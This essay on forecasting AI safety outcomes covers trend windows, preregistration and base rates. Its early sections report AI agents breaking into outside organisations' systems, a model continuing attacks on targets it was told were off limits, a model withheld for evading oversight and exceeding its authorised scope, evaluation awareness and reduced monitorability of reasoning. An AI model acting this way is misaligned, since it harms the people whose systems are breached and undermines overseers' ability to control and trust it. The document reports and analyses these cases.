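New results have appeared in all eight series since Leike's post. Most come from the companies themselves, including those in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (both 2026) and its announcement *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* covers AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* covers that model's monitorability. The table's figure for evaluation awareness comes from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of third-party notes on Claude Mythos Preview, so it is less reliable than the others.

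| Series | Change | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment scores | Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model Anthropic had tested | Better | Anthropic |
| Misbehaviour in real use | Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions monitored inside Anthropic, about the same rate as Mythos 5 | Level | Anthropic |
| Serious incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several from July onwards | Unclear without comparable earlier counts | Company disclosures |
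| Outside tests | Simulated attacks on software suppliers succeeded in 0% of runs with GPT-5.5, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% with GPT-6 Astra | Worse | Eastern Eye |
| Honesty | Opus 5 invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 but was more accurate overall | Mixed | Anthropic |
| Resistance to misuse | GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Better | OpenAI |
| | Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared | Worse | Anthropic |
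| Evaluation awareness | About 30% higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, mostly because of how the model phrased refusals | Probably worse | *Automated Behavioral Audit* |
| Monitorability | People could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially less well than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Worse | eWeek |

Leike deserves some credit because he named the misalignment score as his best measure in January and it went on to improve. But a forecaster who looked only at that score would have missed most of the bad news. Counting the rows and applying the ratios from the invented example would also be a mistake, because the results cover different companies and models, some reflect the same underlying changes, and journalists had more reason to report the alarming ones.

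The misalignment series is less smooth than a chart of its best results would suggest. In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 only roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had already scored about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, which left little room to improve on that measure. By September, Anthropic had widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The change was sensible, but nobody can combine the new scores with those from 2025 in one series unless Anthropic retests the older models.

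AISI's figures need as much care. A rising success rate can reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness, because a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail. AISI also ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards for the Astra tests, and noted that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. But greater skill doesn't explain why Astra sometimes continued after the testers explicitly told it that targets not on their list were off limits.

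Anthropic's overall risk rating rose even as its misalignment score improved. When it released Opus 5 in July, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" on 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents had left it more uncertain. It kept that rating three weeks later for Opus 5.5, the model with the best misalignment score.

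The two results are compatible because the rating covers much more than the score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* supports the rating with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if something went wrong. The alignment tests are one of four supports for one of those claims. A hopeful writer could accurately report the model's record score, while a worried one could accurately report its higher risk rating.

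### What the companies leave out

In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The decision suggests that OpenAI's release tests can stop a bad model. It also means a chart of released models will not include this one. If companies release only the models that pass, such a chart will make their models look better than a chart of every model they have built.

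Companies may use unreleased models internally, and those models can still cause harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI had neither released nor named. A chart of released models would leave out the second model.

Companies also choose which tests to run and publish. Mowshowitz complains in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's report on that model was thin compared with Anthropic's, and proposes that every company run every test that any of them runs. This would reduce selection bias, because a company could no longer look good by skipping a test it would do badly on.

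In the same OpenAI report, GPT-5.5 more often gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human, but less often passed off partial answers as complete or made up tool results. OpenAI suggested that false positives might explain the bad results and planned to investigate. If it checks only the bad results, it will correct errors that make the model look worse and leave in errors that make it look better.

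Outside reviewers can help, though a company may control what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument under terms that let the company redact or veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known about the review.

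METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

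### Counting incidents without counting uses

Pessimists can select evidence by collecting incidents, and 2026 has had many. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and that the company found more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. These are serious failures, but a list of incidents can't show whether models are becoming less aligned without information about how many times companies ran the models and how hard they looked for failures.

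Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run their agents 500 million times in a year. If alignment is sound, one run in 100 million causes a serious incident, for an expected total of 5. If it isn't, one in 10 million does, for an expected total of 50. At least one incident is almost certain either way, so the fact that incidents have occurred favours bad alignment by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.007. This evidence is nearly as weak as the optimist's report that at least one of eight series improved. The actual number of incidents would be much stronger evidence.

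Anthropic has published some of the figures needed for a real calculation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

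One search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. A smaller search found three in 141,000, or one in 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times as high. The larger search included many runs in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so its rate understates how often models misbehave when they can. The smaller search covered unusual security tests, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. A careful forecast, whether pessimistic or optimistic, would give both rates.

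A trend also depends on what counts as one incident. According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or as a thousand. The agents were working on related tasks and influenced one another, so counting each as an independent failure would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

However, the number of serious failures can rise even as their rate falls. If the rate halves while companies give models five times as many high-stakes tasks, the number of failures rises by a factor of 2.5. Barak has a similar worry, that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. The rate helps a forecaster judge whether training methods are getting better, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires knowing the total number of failures and how much damage each could do.

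Even one incident can refute a claim that something never happens. Leike reported that blackmail and similar behaviour had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. The fourth incident in Anthropic's account, which took place that same January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It was a different kind of failure, so it doesn't contradict his figure, but it shows that a model could do serious harm in a way the figure did not measure.

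## Preregistering a trend forecast

A forecaster who has listed her series in advance can still decide, after seeing the results, where each trend began and what counts as bad news. Preregistration prevents this by requiring her to make a dated record of her prediction and the method of judging it before she sees the data.

### One series, three dates

A trend line's start date can matter more than anything else in the forecast. When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, the longest was Claude Opus 4.5's, at 320 minutes for a 50% success rate. Anthropic had released that model in November 2025. METR published three doubling times, each for a trend line with a different start date. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 31 times 320 minutes, or nearly five doublings.

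| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours in |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |

Someone who hopes society will have time to prepare can reasonably choose July 2028 because it uses the longest record, while someone who wants to raise an alarm can reasonably choose February 2027 because it uses the most recent data. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the first sign of the faster trend rested on only six data points, and a slower pace will probably return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

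Measurement error matters less here than the choice of window. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the low end gives January 2028 and starting from the high end gives April 2027, a gap of nine months. The dates from the three windows span 17 months.

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, did not show which trend was right either. The three trends implied horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours at that date. METR's estimate was higher, at 12 hours, but its wide confidence interval contained all three. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the whole series shows a clear trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over a few months. A forecaster who had not recorded her window in January could still have picked any of the three trends in March.

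### What to record

A preregistered forecast needs to state the outcome, the data series, the start date, the curve, a rule for revised data, who will judge the forecast and when, and what result would count against the forecaster.

A preregistered forecast needs to define its outcome in words that a stranger could apply. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a hopeful forecast whose writer published it because an unregistered prediction "doesn't count". It predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and METR has estimated that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Whether either development counts against the forecast depends on how one interprets "particularly" and "meaningfully".

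Vague forecasts also have an unfair advantage. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when each one is unlikely. A reviewer who only counts correct predictions will therefore reward the forecasters who committed to the least. *2025 in AI predictions* includes both vague and specific forecasts. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year as "mostly false", and notes that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and that outcome was easy to judge.

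The forecaster has to say who publishes the series and which models it includes. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. When the company's unreleased models are added, progress appears to be accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, but that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. A forecaster who says only that "AI progress will not accelerate" could find support somewhere in that range.

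The date of judgement needs similar care. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or never. "The longest horizon at the end of 2026" could therefore mean either the longest that METR has published by then or the longest it eventually publishes for a model released by then.

The forecaster should also record in advance how they will interpret the result. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but points out that the two expectations need not go together. Two people can expect the same scores and disagree about how strong those scores are as evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Similarly, in hopeful forecasts, one person may treat falling misalignment scores as strong evidence of a benign transition and another may treat them as almost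 none. If they don't write this down, each can decide how much the scores matter after seeing them.

Finally, she has to publish all her forecasts in one place. Otherwise she could privately timestamp three forecasts in January, one for each row of the table above, and later reveal only the one that came true.

### A filled-in form

The example below is for a forecaster who gives a benign transition a 70% chance. It uses a series of incidents, and all its figures are invented.

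| Entry | What she records on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The number of events in 2027 in which an AI model enters another organisation's computer systems without permission. Attacks that a person ordered do not count. |
| Series | Events that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google disclose. Any number of agents working on one operation make one event. |
| Start date | 1 July 2026 |
| Curve | A constant rate. Four events in the second half of 2026 imply eight in 2027, with an 80% range of 4 to 13. |
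| Revised data | An event counts in the year it happened, even if the company finds it later. Corrections count if the company publishes them before the date of judgement. |
| Date of judgement | 31 March 2028 |
| Judge | Two named people outside the companies, one of whom expects a bad transition. A third decides if they disagree. |
| Result against her | Twelve or more events. She would lower her probability of a benign transition from 70% to 48%. With fewer than twelve, she would raise it to 74%. |

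The last row follows from two judgements she also records. She gives twelve or more events a 10% chance if the transition will be benign and a 25% chance if it won't. The chance of at least twelve is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 15%. A year with twelve or more events would lower her probability of a benign transition by 22 points, but a year with fewer would raise it by only 4, because she already expected fewer. If she later says that a quiet 2027 has made her almost certain of a good outcome, anyone can use these figures to show that she is claiming too much.

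An opponent could object to the start date because companies disclosed several serious incidents from July 2026 onwards, so a base drawn from those months may be unusually high. A forecaster who predicted a fall from that base would probably be right even if safety didn't improve. The form above contains a predicted number instead of a fall, but a high base still makes eight events look normal. If the opponent objects before the forecaster registers, the forecaster can still choose a longer base period.

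Someone who expects a catastrophe can fill in the same form. In the last row, she should write a count low enough to reassure her, such as three or fewer, and how much it would reassure her.

### What preregistration changed in other sciences

Medical researchers have used preregistration on a large scale for longer than researchers in most other fields. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Around 2000, researchers began to register that outcome publicly in advance. Of the 25 trials published later, only 2 (8%) found a benefit. Other things also changed over those years. For example, new drugs may have had to compete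 with better existing care, though the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo stayed about the same.

Psychology shows a similar gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Preregistration alone doesn't explain this difference, because journals could no longer reject a Registered Report for a disappointing result, and researchers may have chosen the format for their riskier ideas.

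Researchers also often depart from their plans. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal Psychological Science. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the others, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Plans are often vague, too. In *Ensuring the Quality and Specificity of Preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) found that a detailed form left researchers fewer choices than an open-ended one, although neither removed every choice.

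Some critics doubt that preregistration is worth much. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that recording a prediction does not improve a weak theory. Their objection applies with some force to forecasts that the AI transition will go well, because preregistering a trend does not support the premise linking the trend to that outcome.

Some AI forecasters may already know the result they are predicting when they preregister. Medical researchers usually register a trial before its results exist, but an AI company may finish a model months before the public sees it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. An employee who registered a forecast of the next public score that November might already have seen the score.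 People with inside access should therefore state which unpublished results they know, even if they can't reveal them.

### Predictions about models that did not yet exist

One group of researchers has used preregistration on AI data with encouraging results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict how well a language model would do on a hard task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. They collected scores for 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts those three numbers into a predicted score on the hard task:

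predicted error = h × σ(β·S + α)

Here S stands for the model's three numbers, σ is the S-shaped function, and h, β and α are values the researchers fitted to the data.

Ruan and colleagues first fitted their curves to the weaker 47 of 77 language models and tested them on the stronger 30. This is a useful check, but researchers who can already see the stronger models' results may adjust the method until it predicts them. So in May 2024 they published their curves and promised to test them on new models four months later. By 1 September they had results for 20 models released since May, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves accurately predicted the new scores on tasks such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had described these as abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

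Despite this success, the curve can't do everything a trend-based forecast must. It needs the new model's ordinary benchmark scores before it can predict anything, so it can't give a date by which some model will reach a given level. The researchers also checked their own predictions, though others can repeat the work with the data and code they released. A similar exercise for a misalignment score would use a new model's behaviour on familiar scenarios to predict its behaviour on scenarios its developer has never used. A failed prediction would be a warning that good scores on familiar scenarios do not carry over to new ones.

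### How the writers of AI 2027 graded themselves

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions, in April 2025. In early 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

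The figure of 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Averaging all 15 predictions separately gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less important than capabilities. This is reasonable, but they chose the method after the results were in.

The choice also affects their forecasts. In August 2026 they suggested dividing the time the scenario allowed for a milestone by the measured pace. *AI 2027* allowed 1.75 years, from April 2025, for AI to take over coding at a leading company. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that milestone would arrive around December 2027, and at 84%, around May 2027.

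Other grades depended on what counted as the prediction. The forecasters had published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as a central trajectory from their model. Either standard is defensible, because people saw the graph but the forecasters believed the model. A preregistration should therefore include both the formula and the numbers, and state which one counts if they disagree.

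The forecasters also revised the starting point for one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project explains that a METR study published after the scenario found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025, which made the later figure look far behind schedule. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said they were unsure how best to handle this.

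The written predictions were harder to grade than the numerical ones. The scenario predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then, in July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not encourage, and users had encouraged some of Grok's. The graders called the incident a potential counterexample but did not settle the question. One reader complained that the scenario predicted "frequent" model updates without saying how often. Hopeful forecasts depend on claims that models are aligned, but another commenter, on a LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade such a claim until something goes badly wrong.

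When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead repeated the exercise in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the grade had risen to 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, because the new grading left out older predictions about computing power and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench. Old predictions are less informative about the current pace, but to show how much the world had changed, the graders would also have needed to apply their original method to the August data.

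It is hard to guess which way the forecasters' motives would bias them, because they hoped for slow progress even though it would prove their forecast wrong. They disclosed every choice described above, and AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been "subconsciously biased" when they chose values for their model. They tried not to look at the model's output while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of a simpler version before he set some of his values.

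In November, the forecasts that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had recorded in August clearly failed. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If a rival had given it 20%, the result would favour the rival by more than five to one. Without the August record, they could have told themselves that they had half expected the speed-up.

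The forecasters then all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. This revision was much less constrained than the forecast it replaced. The factor of 1.7 combines METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. The forecasters could have guarded against this in August by recording how much a given METR result would change their forecasts.

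### When the measure changes first

AI data change so quickly that even a careful forecast may become impossible to check. Extrapolating the three METR trends gives a longest horizon of about 22, 45 or 122 hours at the end of 2026. The largest figure is more than five times the smallest, so a year should be enough to show which trend was closest. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It called its new set of tasks nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), only a month after introducing it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

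A forecaster can name a fallback measure in advance, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a rule for converting time horizons to it. Naam's rule of thumb was about five index points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. If it also held for the 50% horizon, the gap between 22 and 122 hours would be about 12 points. But the rule comes from past models and may fail at the levels where the forecaster needs it. Or she can predict when the horizon will pass a level that METR can still measure. The three trends reach 12 hours in March, April and July 2026. That forecast is easy to judge, but it tests the trends only over the next few months.

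Revising a measure can change a forecast even when the measure still works. For its January update, METR went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 more. Its time horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who used that window would have predicted that models would reach a 167-hour horizon in March 2028 with the old data and in September 2027 with the new, though no model had improved. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

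In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Lowering only the starting value by 20% would delay each of the three dates by one to two months. In June 2026, Epoch AI also fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would have risen from 40% to 47% without any new ability.

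A forecaster can deal with revisions by choosing an anchor, a model that appears in both versions of the data, and rescaling her forecast by the change in that model's score. If she had predicted 1,000 minutes under METR's old tasks, her prediction under the new ones becomes about 1,110 minutes with Opus 4.5 as the anchor and 1,550 with GPT-5. She therefore has to name the anchor in advance too, and accept that it may turn out to be a bad one. Another rule is to accept corrections of mistakes but ignore changes in what the publisher measures. That would work for the March correction but not for the January update, in which METR removed faulty tasks and added harder ones at the same time.

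The forecaster also needs a rule for deciding when the trend has changed speed, or she will declare a break whenever it suits her. She could promise to keep her curve until three new models in a row land above her 80% range, or three in a row below it. If her range is right and the errors are independent, three models in a row will land above it by chance only one time in a thousand. But if METR measures one model every two months, she will keep using the old trend for about half a year after it has ended, long enough for a horizon that doubles every three months to quadruple. Changing course after a single surprise would be quicker, but one model in five would trigger the change by chance. She could also spread her forecast across all three windows. She would then be wrong less often, but she would get little credit for being right with a range of 22 to 122 hours.

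Some forecasting questions stop mattering while the measure they rely on still works. Lifland and colleagues used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding, but by August they thought it unclear what horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A forecast about the horizon could therefore come true after it had stopped mattering. They had also been unclear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and in August they decided that the dates assume development as fast as technically possible. If governments do intervene, nobody will be able to tell whether those forecasts were right.

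Doubts about a question often appear after a bad result. A forecaster can reduce this problem by recording in advance what would void a question, who decides, and which question replaces it. The largest error in the August grading concerned how much the public cares about AI, and the forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey. They may well be right, but they kept the miss in their record. Suppose a less scrupulous forecaster registers 20 predictions, voids six and gets ten of the other 14 right. She can advertise a success rate of 71%, but if the six voided predictions would all have failed, her true rate was 50%. She should therefore publish the voided predictions beside the rest.

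## Starting from base rates

The forecaster who filled in the form above started with a 70% chance of a benign transition but didn't explain on the form where she got that number. If she started from a base rate, her starting point would depend less on her hopes. An insurer who knows only that a new customer is 19 starts with the accident rate of 19-year-old drivers and adjusts it as he learns more about the customer. Forecasters call the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate its reference class.

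A forecaster's hopes can still influence which cases she counts as comparable, so she should list every reference class a reasonable person might use before calculating any rates. She should then report all the rates, including the ones she dislikes. Finally, she chooses a starting figure and records the size of each adjustment and the reason for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her reference classes give a 2% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 49. She triples the odds because AI agents can act without a person's instructions, which passenger aircraft can't. She then halves them because companies and governments are already looking for the danger. The odds become 1.5 to 49, or about 3%. A reader who thinks nobody is looking very hard can undo the halving and get about 6%.

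Adjusting a base rate can also reintroduce selection bias. Four reasons for worry that each double the odds would raise a 2% base rate to about 25%, while four reasons for calm that each halve the odds would lower it to about 0.1%. Anyone who knows the subject can think of four reasons on either side, so a forecaster should also list the adjustments she rejected.

### One event, many classes

*The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), by the philosopher Alan Hájek, explains why nobody can simply look up the right class. The probability of an event changes with how one classifies it, and nothing about the event makes one classification the right one. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one chance of reaching 80 when classified as a smoker and another when classified as a marathon runner. The class of smokers who run marathons fits him better but contains fewer people,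 and the class that fits him perfectly contains only him.

Many philosophers had thought the reference class problem affected only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects the other main accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, unless the account is so permissive that it gives no guidance. His solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A man who smokes and runs has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and both can be correct. This settles what the probabilities are, but he still has to decide which one to use when planning his pension. An AI forecaster has the same difficulty, because "the base rate of AI catastrophe" has no meaning until she names the reference class.

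Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead writer of *AI 2027*, complained about a related confusion in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Psychologists had used "outside view" to mean judging a case by how similar cases turned out. People discussing AI were also using it to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. Forecasting research supports using reference classes, but it doesn't automatically support the other methods. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method.

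His advice helps with an argument that Williams gives for doubting that superintelligence will soon transform the world, which is that crazy things rarely happen. Williams doesn't consider any of the sceptics' arguments decisive, and nobody has counted the cases behind this one. To turn it into a base rate, someone would have to collect predictions that sounded crazy when people made them and find out how many came true. The answer would depend heavily on the field. In AI mathematics, for example, Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and that others have verified it.

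### Seventy safe years, or four

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and a forecaster might hope to turn that fact into a number. The standard tool is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century and applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives this chance that it will happen on the next one:

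(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the event has the same chance of happening in every trial, and that before the first trial every possible value of that chance was equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

Let each year be a trial, and let a catastrophe be an event in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. AI research got its name in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, so the record contains 70 years and no catastrophes. The calculation for the next ten years goes like this:

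1. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year is (0 + 1) / (70 + 2), or 1/72, so the chance of a safe year is 71/72.
2. If that year is safe, the record grows to 71 years, and the chance that the next year is safe rises to 72/73.
3. The chance that all ten years are safe is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 71/81, which is 88%.
4. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 12%.

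The general formula for the probability of at least one unsafe year in the next m years, after n safe ones, is m / (n + m + 1). The result varies widely with the starting point chosen.

| Start of the record | Safe years | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests | 14 | 40% |
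| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 67% |
| Today | 0 | 91% |

All four rows use the same evidence, that no catastrophe has happened, and differ only in their start date. Someone who wants reassurance can cite the field's 70-year safety record, and someone who wants to raise an alarm can reply that modern AI has existed for only four years. Counting in months instead of years has little effect by comparison, leaving the first figure at 12% and raising the ChatGPT figure from 67% to 71%.

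Neither 12% nor 67% is a serious estimate. Most of the 70 years contained no AI that could have killed a large number of people if it had tried, so they shouldn't count as evidence of safety. The four-year record is too short to outweigh the rule's starting assumption, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. The rule also doesn't take into account what kind of event it is predicting, so it gives the same 67% to any event that hasn't happened since ChatGPT came out, however implausible. Statisticians often use a milder assumption, which adds half an imaginary catastrophe and half an imaginary safe year to the record. That cuts the figures to 6% and 45%.

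The 12% is close to some experts' estimates, but the agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make the figure more credible. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote down his probabilities for three kinds of failure, has also put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). But he was estimating a worse event by a different method.

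### The classes each side prefers

Sceptics of catastrophe often point to earlier predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists four dangers that many people expected to destroy civilisation (nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming) and notes that civilisation is still here. After four failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 6 chance (17%) of coming true, which offers little reassurance. Adding 200 failed religious predictions of the end of the world would lower the chance to 0.5%. The article leaves out religious movements, reasonably, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas the modern predictions are of ruin caused by technology.

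Some of those predictions haven't failed. A nuclear war could still happen, and warnings about other dangers may have helped prevent them. Palladium accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the pattern.

Other writers choose a different set of failures. deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, compares today's claims about AI with respected scientists' wild predictions about the Human Genome Project. This class is exaggerated claims about change, so it counts as much against a forecast that AI will soon cure most diseases as against a forecast of doom. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that AI doomers' predictions in particular have almost all been wrong.

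Mock's main complaint is that the forecasters misjudged how politicians would behave. The forecasters' record on what AI would be able to do looks better. Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. A reviewer could make the same group's record look good or bad by choosing which predictions to grade.

People who expect a benign transition also cite technologies that became safe, usually passenger aircraft, and flying did become far safer over the twentieth century. But a list of technologies still in use leaves out those that people gave up on, such as hydrogen-filled passenger airships. It may also leave out products that stayed dangerous for a long time, such as leaded petrol, which was sold for decades after scientists first warned about it. The larger question is whether people could make AI safer by learning from its failures,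 as investigators made flying safer by studying crashes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's hopeful view, that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, amounts to a claim that they could.

Early accidents in new industries support a gloomier view of the same history. Nuclear power, for example, was about three decades old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. A forecaster who uses this reference class should be nearly certain that serious AI accidents will happen, and some already have in 2026. But no industrial accident has come close to killing a tenth of humanity, so the class gives almost no support to a forecast of global catastrophe. Two people can therefore use it to argue for opposite conclusions if one counts accidents and the other counts global catastrophes.

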